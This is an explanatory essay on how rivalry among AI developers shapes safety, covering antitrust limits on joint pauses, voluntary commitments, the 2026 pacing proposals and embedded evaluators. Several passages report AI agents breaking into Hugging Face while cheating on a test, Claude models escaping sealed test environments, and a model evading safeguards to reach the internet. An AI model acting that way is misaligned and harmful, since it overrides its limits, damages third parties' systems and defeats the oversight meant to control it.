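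There are other reasons for caution in applying the results to companies. The participants were individuals playing for small sums, and 44 per cent of them were South African. They could see their opponent's choices, progress and accumulated risk, whereas Google can't see that much of what OpenAI is doing. A setback hurt only the player who had it, while the models above deal with disasters that hurt everyone. Companies also have boards, lawyers and customers, and can talk to each other. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people match a rival's recklessness in a simple race, but only weak evidence of how far a company would.

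*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts in which competitive dynamics ranked among the five most severe of 24 AI risks. On average, the experts put the chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe within five years at 16.6 per cent if companies and governments carried on as before, and at 10 per cent or less with practical safeguards in place. The definition covered races between states as well as companies, and a financial loss of over $100bn counted as a catastrophe. These estimates are opinions, so they don't provide independent evidence that the models are right.

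### When safety helps a company compete

Rivalry could also make companies safer. If customers prefer safer products and can identify them, a careless company has to charge less or lose sales. An accident also damages its reputation, and injured people can sue. Askell and colleagues set out this argument before explaining why it may fail for AI.

The earlier formula for the cost of delay can include this benefit. In the example with easy switching, which again uses invented numbers, a three-month delay cost a company $120m. If testing during those months wins it cautious customers who together pay $5m a month and stay for two years, it recovers the $120m. Easy switching increases the loss from waiting, but it can also increase the gain from safety, and it makes an accident more expensive.

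The best evidence for this comes from other industries. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market first, yet they don't generally compete by cutting safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and customers together make safety failures expensive enough to discourage it. That supports the argument, but it doesn't show that customers alone would be enough. Their paper contains no sales figures showing that buyers of AI pay more for a safer model.

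Customers can reward only the kinds of safety they can judge. A business can check fairly quickly whether a coding tool deletes files or leaks data, but it can't easily check whether the model would help somebody build a weapon. If it did, most of the victims wouldn't be the developer's customers.

Cars have the same problem on a smaller scale. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a brake fault that endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. When Microsoft called for regulation of facial recognition that year, it described a similar problem in its own industry, where a company that pays for safeguards against misuse may not recover the cost if its competitors are free to do without them.

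Liability can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, but only up to what it can afford. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10trn of damage, the expected harm is $100bn. A developer worth $1trn can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $10bn, and it has a financial reason to consider only a tenth of the expected harm. Courts may also find it hard to decide who is responsible, especially if the harm is spread across many people.

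Competition on safety can also discourage cooperation on it. A company that wins customers because its model is harder to misuse has a reason to keep its methods secret, and perhaps to publicise its competitors' failures. Its products could become safer while it shared less with other developers.

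## How competition law limits safety agreements between rivals

Competition law may forbid companies from sharing safety work or agreeing to wait for one another. The legal risk grows as the companies become closer rivals. If Nvidia and Meta had agreed in 2015 to delay their next products by six months, each company's customers could still have gone to its competitors, because Nvidia sold graphics chips and Meta sold advertising. If OpenAI and Anthropic made the same agreement today, many customers would have to wait for both the product they wanted and the best alternative to it.

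Overlap can therefore reduce cooperation even if both companies want to wait, an effect the game models leave out. Google and Meta both argued in their monopoly cases that they faced more competitors than the government admitted. That defence could count against them when they make safety agreements, because the more competitors a company has, the more of its agreements are between competitors.

American agencies once followed guidelines from 2000 under which they would not challenge a collaboration whose members together had 20 per cent or less of each market it affected, as Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations* explains. Menlo Ventures estimates that at the end of 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had more than that share of businesses' spending on AI models, so none of the three could have used the rule, even with a tiny partner. The agencies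 would look more closely at a collaboration above 20 per cent, but it wasn't automatically illegal.

### The American test

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff has to prove there was an agreement, so a company that pauses on its own doesn't break this rule, even if it hopes others will follow.

Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, as illegal per se, without considering the companies' reasons. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition, the companies can respond that it also benefits competition, and the plaintiff can then argue that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefits. Courts sometimes apply this test to output restrictions too, if the product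 couldn't exist without them. Sports teams, for example, have to agree on rules before they can sell a match.

Rivals may not be able to defend an agreement in court by arguing that it prevents a disaster. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing prices with a client who hadn't yet chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defense without deciding whether the claim was true. It held that Congress had already chosen competition, so companies can't defend a restriction by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

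The Court left room for rules that make competition work better. If buyers can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one, a common test could help them choose, and courts can count that as a benefit. It is much less clear whether courts can also count the protection of people who never bought a model. Customers are least likely to pay for those people's safety, so the market protects them least, and the law may block an agreement to protect them.

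Lawyers disagree about how far the 1978 ruling goes. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, one antitrust expert thought the ruling arguably stopped agencies from weighing safety against lost competition at all. Another thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation.

### The European test

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Its examples include agreements that limit or control "technical development, or investment", a description that closely fits a joint pause in AI training. If an agreement restricts competition by its object, a competition authority doesn't have to prove an actual effect.

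Companies can still defend an agreement if it meets four conditions:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
3. The restrictions are indispensable to that benefit.
4. The agreement doesn't let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

European law gives safety more room than the American test does. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines allow some benefits to society as a whole to count, provided that most of the customers are among those who benefit. A lower risk of catastrophe would help customers along with everyone else. The fourth condition, that the agreement must not eliminate competition, is harder to meet. If all the leading developers join, little competition may remain in what they have agreed to restrict, but an agreement that leaves one of them out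 may do little for safety.

Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & antitrust*, assessed fourteen forms of AI cooperation under European law and concluded that several could infringe Article 101. The fourteen range from sharing out "windfall" profits to helping a competitor to slow the race.

OpenAI's charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, examines this promise under American law. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but the other company would presumably have to accept its help, and the two might then have an illegal agreement to restrict output.

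### When carmakers held back pollution controls

In January 1969 the US Department of Justice sued four American carmakers and their trade association, accusing them of having agreed since 1953 not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The companies shared their patents for these devices royalty-free, but according to the government, they had also agreed to install the devices only on a common date, so none of them could put pressure on the others by going first. The defendants settled that autumn without admitting wrongdoing, so no court ruled on the accusation.

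In a similar case in 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875m for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, although all three had the technology to do so. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission did not object to other parts of their cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the cleaning-fluid tanks.

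AI developers could make the same sort of agreement with good intentions. Suppose five of them agree to share every new safeguard and introduce each one at the same time. A company that invents a better safeguard then gains nothing by using it early, and all five must wait for the slowest. An agreement on a minimum level of safety avoids this problem if each company is free to do more.

### Applying the tests to four agreements

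Sharing vulnerability reports is the safest of the four. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies could share technical information about cyber threats with little antitrust risk, and in 2015 Congress passed an antitrust exemption for such sharing. A report that a certain kind of disguised request gets past a model's safeguards is similar. But if the report adds that the weakness affects a model due out in March, competitors also learn a release date. Companies can reduce the risk under both American and European law by leaving such details out. The 2015 exemption covers threats to computer systems, so it probably doesn't extend to a trick that makes a model give advice on weapons.

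A common testing standard is usually legal as well, but companies can misuse one to keep others out. In the 1980s American steel companies recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic pipes for electrical wiring. The proposal failed by four votes, and the Supreme Court refused to exempt the steel companies' conduct from antitrust law. AI developers could exclude rivals less visibly by backing an expensive test. A large platform could easily afford a test that costs $20m to run, but a start-up might have to give up. European guidelines generally accept a standard if anyone can help to write it, the process is open and nobody has to adopt it.

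American law gives standards bodies some protection under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, as amended in 2004. Courts must judge them under the rule of reason, and a body that notifies the government can limit its damages. These protections cover the body but not the companies that take part in it.

A shared release threshold is harder to classify. Suppose four developers agree not to release any model that gives more than a certain amount of help with biological weapons until safeguards are ready. A plaintiff would say that they had agreed not to sell a product. The developers could answer that buyers can't check this danger for themselves and will buy more if they trust every model on the market. That might persuade a court to use the rule of reason. Arguing that competition would otherwise push companies into releasing dangerous models wouldn't help, because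 the engineers made a similar argument in 1978 and lost.

In Europe the developers would have to show that separate thresholds wouldn't work. Close rivalry makes a joint threshold more suspicious, but it might also help the developers make their case, because a developer that waits alone loses more to close rivals.

A joint pause in training is the riskiest. Felstead goes through four versions of a 2023 scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers stop work when tests find dangerous abilities in a model:

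| Version | How it works | Risk under section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure. | Low, because there is no agreement. |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to pause when any member's model fails the tests. | High. Courts would ordinarily treat it as illegal per se. |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer signs separately with the same auditor, and all of them pause when one model fails. | Still serious, but independent and objective tests would support an argument for the rule of reason. |
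| Pausing requirement | Developers obey a law that tells them to pause. | None. |

*AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, likewise warns that a court could see a coordinated slowdown as an agreement to restrict output. An agreement to pause training would also be hard to defend in Europe, at least if the developers couldn't show that a shorter or narrower pause would have failed.

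### Guidance or an exemption

Felstead thinks that most safety cooperation would survive a legal challenge, but that uncertainty still discourages companies from trying it. He suggests several remedies:

- **A business review letter.** Companies describe a plan to the Justice Department, which may say that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't state its intentions. The answer doesn't prevent it from changing its mind.
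- **New guidelines.** The agencies could name kinds of safety research that they won't challenge, or promise to judge them under the rule of reason.
- **A change to the 1993 Act.** The Act excludes output restrictions from its protection. Congress could admit safety pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review.
- **An exemption for sharing information.** The Law Reform Institute drafted a bill in May 2025 that would copy the cybersecurity exemption for risks from frontier models.

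Letters and guidelines are quicker than legislation, but they don't bind private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses. As a hypothetical example, suppose an illegal slowdown reduced the value of a subscription by $2 a month for each of 10 million people over six months. They would lose $120m in total, and a court could award them $360m. A company might reasonably want Congress to protect such agreements by law before it joins one.

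Many people who enforce or study antitrust law distrust the AI companies' request for a waiver from it. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said in September 2026 that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging" (quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies have also asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

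The word "plus" in Ferguson's remark matters because an exemption on its own binds nobody outside the agreement, so if only the leaders paused, a newcomer could catch up. The leaders would be much better protected if regulators then made everyone follow rules that the leaders had written. The platforms could also refuse cloud computing to companies that hadn't joined. These are good reasons not to give a broad exemption for thresholds and pauses, but much weaker reasons to object to an exemption for technical reports, which would probably change little anyway.

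Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts preferred guidance to an exemption. One pointed out that industries had often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought that developers lacked the incentives to keep people safe and that the government should regulate them directly. A legal requirement to pause would avoid the antitrust problem.

### The position in December 2026

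The American agencies withdrew their guidelines from 2000 in December 2024. In February 2026 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a replacement, and Ferguson said the withdrawal had left "millions of businesses in the dark". The agencies were still working on the replacement in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In mid-November the Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance on AI safety.

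Requests for an exemption became prominent in September 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down and said some safety conversations would need a "narrow waiver". On 17 September Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the government was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity statement for AI. He offered to meet any laboratory with a concern, but said none had asked (Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* later reported that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption.

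If antitrust law was the laboratories' main obstacle, it seems a little odd that they hadn't asked for a meeting. They may have worried that an unclear answer would leave them worse off, and a favourable one wouldn't have stopped private lawsuits. OpenAI's Sam Altman also said that the companies needn't wait for an exemption to begin. The legal risk is real, but it can't fully explain why companies fail to cooperate, especially on the cheaper measures that are probably already legal.

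The day after Woodward spoke, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. They say the companies illegally agreed to slow down, and that this makes their subscriptions less valuable. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and doesn't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. Echoing the engineers' case, the plaintiffs argue that companies may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

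The plaintiffs will probably have trouble proving an agreement, because a company can say a competitor is right about safety without promising to slow down. But they also treat Amodei's remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. If courts accept that, companies will have another reason not to ask for permission in public. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the judge refused in November to separate SpaceXAI from the case.

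On 3 December the Justice Department published a nine-page memo on how companies should use AI under existing law. The department said it wouldn't act as a "general regulator" of AI and advised companies to keep rigorous internal controls, according to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026).

The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating AI companies, but mainly over possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers. On 30 September it confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The investigation also covers METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities (Capelouto and Gold, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, 2026). It doesn't focus on the cloud partnerships that the commission studied in 2024, and the commission hasn't said whether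 it has found any violations (Keith, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, 2026). The investigation could still make companies more cautious about sharing incident reports, since the commission might demand copies of whatever they send each other.

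## What the companies agreed on safety as their markets converged, 2023 to December 2026

The companies first promised to share safety information with one another in July 2023, more than three years before Dario Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver. On 21 July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Inflection, a chatbot start-up, accepted eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They agreed to have internal and external testers attack their models before release to find dangerous behaviour, to protect unreleased model weights, and to publish what each model could and couldn't do. They agreed only to "work toward" sharing safety information with each other and with governments. Nvidia signed that September and Apple in July 2024.

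Wang, Huang and colleagues later scored all sixteen signatories on what they had disclosed, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The average score was a little over 50 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. These scores measure openness as much as conduct, because a company that protects its weights well but doesn't disclose it would also score badly.

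Five days after the White House event, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and good practice. Google and Microsoft took part although they had begun competing over search that February. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. But the members didn't sign an agreement to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new abilities until March 2025, twenty months after the promise to work toward sharing. Rivalry and lawyers may each have caused some of that delay.

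### Seoul and Brussels

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made what looks like a much more demanding promise. The sixteen included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Nvidia joined later, but Apple did not. Each company promised to publish a framework setting out what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would stay below that level. If it couldn't, it would "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

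Each company set its own limits, though, so one could release a model that another's framework would have forbidden without either breaking its commitments. By March 2025, a month after the deadline, twelve of the twenty signatories at the time had published a framework, though xAI's was only a draft. Google had published one, but it took several weeks to publish a safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro after releasing the model that March. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which it denied.

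The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed all of it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Apple and Nvidia weren't on the Commission's list of signatories that August. Meta refused to sign, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said that some of the measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

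Rivalry doesn't explain Meta's refusal very well. Google competes with Meta for advertising and had similar reasons to fear delays in Europe, yet it signed. Meta also has to obey the Act whether or not it signs, and fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide revenue.

That summer OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results on 27 August. Anthropic found two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, more willing than Claude to help with misuse, but judged that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Claude. OpenAI found that Claude declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more and made more mistakes.

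Customers could already use every model in the exchange, so neither company delayed a product or showed the other an unfinished one. Also in August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude over the testing of GPT-5. Still, the two companies were the closest rivals among the laboratories, and it is hard to find more distant competitors that did as much together.

### Safety policies with a clause about competitors

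By then several companies' safety policies included provisions about their competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the safeguards it requires for dangerous models. In April 2025 OpenAI added that, if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

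Other companies had published safety policies that took competitors' actions into account before OpenAI did. A footnote in Anthropic's policy of October 2024 allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because the extra risk from Anthropic would then be small. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its use of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Under Meta's framework, published the same month, the strictest limits apply to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A Meta model would not meet that condition if a competitor had already released an equally dangerous one.

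A reasonable argument for such clauses is that a company protects nobody by withholding weapon instructions that anyone can get from another company's model. The argument is weaker for models that might act against their developers' wishes, because a second uncontrolled model adds its own danger.

The clauses also link the companies' safeguards. Suppose each of five developers has a 10 per cent chance, in a given year, of releasing a dangerous model without safeguards for its own reasons (the numbers are invented). Without the clauses, each developer's safeguards have a 10 per cent chance of failing. If every developer follows whoever goes first, the chance that all five developers' safeguards fail is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. OpenAI's conditions should slow this spread, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

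Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it weakened a promise it had made on introducing its policy in September 2023, to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures couldn't keep up. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the new version dropped this promise for times when Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor. The new version also introduced regular risk reports and a published plan for safety work. So Anthropic withdrew the promise that could be most burdensome and added some that were much less so. The company that talks most about safety thus acted as one would expect if competition makes companies less willing to accept burdensome safety measures.

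### Slowing down separately, summer 2026

Four months later Anthropic's research institute raised the possibility of a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that competition law might prevent such a pause.

Then, in July, a group of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into other organisations' systems, as Tom's Guide recounts in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

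By the end of July, 1,134 employees of AI companies had signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fudenberg and Koh's summary, it urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI down, so it didn't commit any company to slowing down. The signatories included 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta. All other employers, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, accounted for the remaining 18. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

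Three-quarters of the signatures therefore came from two companies that compete directly. Google's smaller number of signatures is more striking because it has many times more employees than Anthropic, though most of them don't work on frontier models. The signatures show that the people closest to the work were worried. They are weaker evidence of what the companies would give up, because an engineer can sign without the company's approval.

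In July Hassabis also proposed an industry body to test frontier models, and other AI leaders endorsed it. Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that by 19 August the frontier seemed almost to have paused. He compared this to a yellow flag in motor racing, when every driver has to slow down and nobody may overtake. He admitted the comparison was imperfect because the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

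### Nine hours in September

Amodei tried to turn these separate decisions into a common plan on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and a more capable version of the group of agents that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. He proposed three steps:

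1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, including ways of checking compliance.

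He wrote that pacing didn't mean halting training, and that a coordinated version would give developers time for safety work without taking away their commercial advantage. As noted earlier, a developer loses little by delaying if its close competitors all wait too. That applies to the second step but not to the first, which Anthropic could take alone because using evaluators doesn't in itself delay anything.

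Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the heads of the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, but they committed to very different things. Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would also adopt embedded evaluators. Hassabis supported the direction. Musk also endorsed the call, but he said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold new abilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

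Musk's version would let companies keep racing without seeing each other's progress, and in the game models, mutual restraint is hardest to sustain when progress is hidden. It would protect the public from dangerous products but would not stop a model from escaping during testing, as OpenAI's agents did.

Zuckerberg wasn't one of the four. Outside the industry, Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

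OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models that month because an internal model had got round its safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). No competitor promised to do the same.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) does not list Amazon, Apple or Microsoft among the signatories, and notes that the accord creates no new legal duties.

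The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reprints much of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

- It will monitor its models during training and use, especially for help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons, and make sure that they don't break into other systems.
- It will "empower an internal team" to check that this monitoring works.
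- It will have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check the same thing.
- It will give an independent committee of its board the job of overseeing all of this and making sure that problems get fixed.

Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step". It is closest to Amodei's first step, but weaker, because an annual visit from an auditor would satisfy it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it has no common auditor or single testing method. The companies' only collective duty is to meet regularly and establish standards and good practice. The text starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is nearly the opposite of coordination.

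It does not limit the pace of development. Two weeks earlier, the heads of four of the six companies had said they wanted a slower pace, so the omission probably reflects the president's views more than theirs.

### The evaluators start work

METR was the first evaluator to get full access under Amodei's pledge. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to these in public without revealing what they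 cover.

Other evaluators work under tighter limits. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish.

The talks had been difficult. Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. The details needed to judge a model's danger are often the ones a competitor would most like to see. A leak from one company to the other would matter much less if they sold unrelated products, so their rivalry makes openness riskier in a fairly direct way.

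OpenAI took longer, signing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In October it had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this.

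Apollo's team of six will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, praised the choice of evaluators but argued that the arrangement fell short of Altman's pledge. He noticed that OpenAI didn't mention the pledge and instead linked the agreements to the White House accord, which asks for less.

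After two months, Anthropic has largely kept its promise and OpenAI has kept part of its own. The evaluators' independence is a separate problem. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, though the two run a joint business group and Anthropic pays for the work. Anthropic says an evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company it examines, yet it is in early talks with Hugging Face. Nvidia, which owns shares in Anthropic, has agreed to buy Hugging Face. If the purchase goes through, Hugging Face's parent company would have a financial interest in Anthropic's success.

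On 5 November, METR published an analysis of Anthropic from an investigation that began before the embedded team started. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The range of uncertainty is wide, roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, according to thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

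Anthropic removed a lot from the report, including the analysis of what might stop the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, admitted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The safety reason may well be sincere, but it depends on competitors being eager to use the roadmap.

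### Six weeks in November

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a federal law covering risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI improving itself, and the pace of the most powerful models. The same day, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pre-training for its next flagship model from November to January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

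Dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees are following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei said they would make up for some, but far from all, of the delay. He also said Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

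A company that has doubled its speed could stop completely for six weeks in every 26 and still be well ahead of its old pace, because in the other 20 weeks it would do what used to take 40. If the real speed-up is only 1.3, the low end of METR's range, those 20 weeks would produce 26 weeks' worth of progress, exactly the old pace.

Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable. Anthropic gives up even less by doing this. If a new model lets researchers work 20 per cent faster than the previous one (an invented figure), then in 14 days with the old model they do what would have taken 11.7 days with the new one, so Anthropic loses a little over two days. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which on the same assumption would set a developer back 10 to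 15 days. That is a substantial part of the seven weeks that a developer typically keeps the technical lead, which may be why he wants the longer period to apply to everyone.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead "at many points", but he gave no figures. The November delay probably costs it less than it seems to, because while computing power is scarce, Anthropic can use chips it doesn't need for pre-training to serve paying customers. Investors didn't seem alarmed either. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, the fuller Chinese edition of the article, reports that Anthropic's shares rose 16 per cent, though a broker recommended them and they joined an index that same day. It also cites Yahoo Finance's view that a longer delay might begin to have an effect in the second half of 2027.

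A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. A company would have to prove its safeguards at one level before moving to the next. They wanted the whole industry to adopt common rules, since a careful company would otherwise lose to careless ones. They suggested tracking progress by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. The companies would therefore have to agree on a measurement before setting a common limit, and that agreement would take little effort.

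The same day, Hassabis endorsed a British proposal for a global pact to keep AI under human control. That week Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was "no path forward without regulation". Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which republishes an Axios article, says that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws or real enforcement. In early October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force", which has 120 days to report, so its findings are due around the start of February 2027.

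The plans drew criticism from both directions. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture" because small developers can't absorb the fixed costs that large laboratories can. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed them as a step in the right direction but thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.

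### Did the companies with the most overlap join least?

The table shows how many of the seven markets in the earlier survey each company sells in, and which safety agreements it joined. The count excludes planned products and products for the company's own use. The survey didn't cover Anthropic or xAI in the same way.

| | Markets | White House commitments, 2023–24 | Frontier Model Forum, by 2024 | Seoul commitments | EU code, August 2025 | White House accord, 2026 |
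|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Apple | 3 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Meta | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | not counted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | not counted | No | No | Yes | Safety chapter | Yes |

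The companies that overlapped in more markets signed, if anything, more safety agreements. Alphabet is in all seven markets and joined every agreement, while Apple is in three and joined only one.

But this is weak evidence that overlap encourages cooperation, because companies that build frontier models enter more of the others' markets and are also the kind that governments invite to sign. Apple buys its most capable models from Google, so a promise about how to train them would hardly affect it. Distance from the frontier explains Apple's row better than overlap does. It may also explain why Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the other four, did not sign the accord, although the list of signatures doesn't show whether they declined or were never asked.

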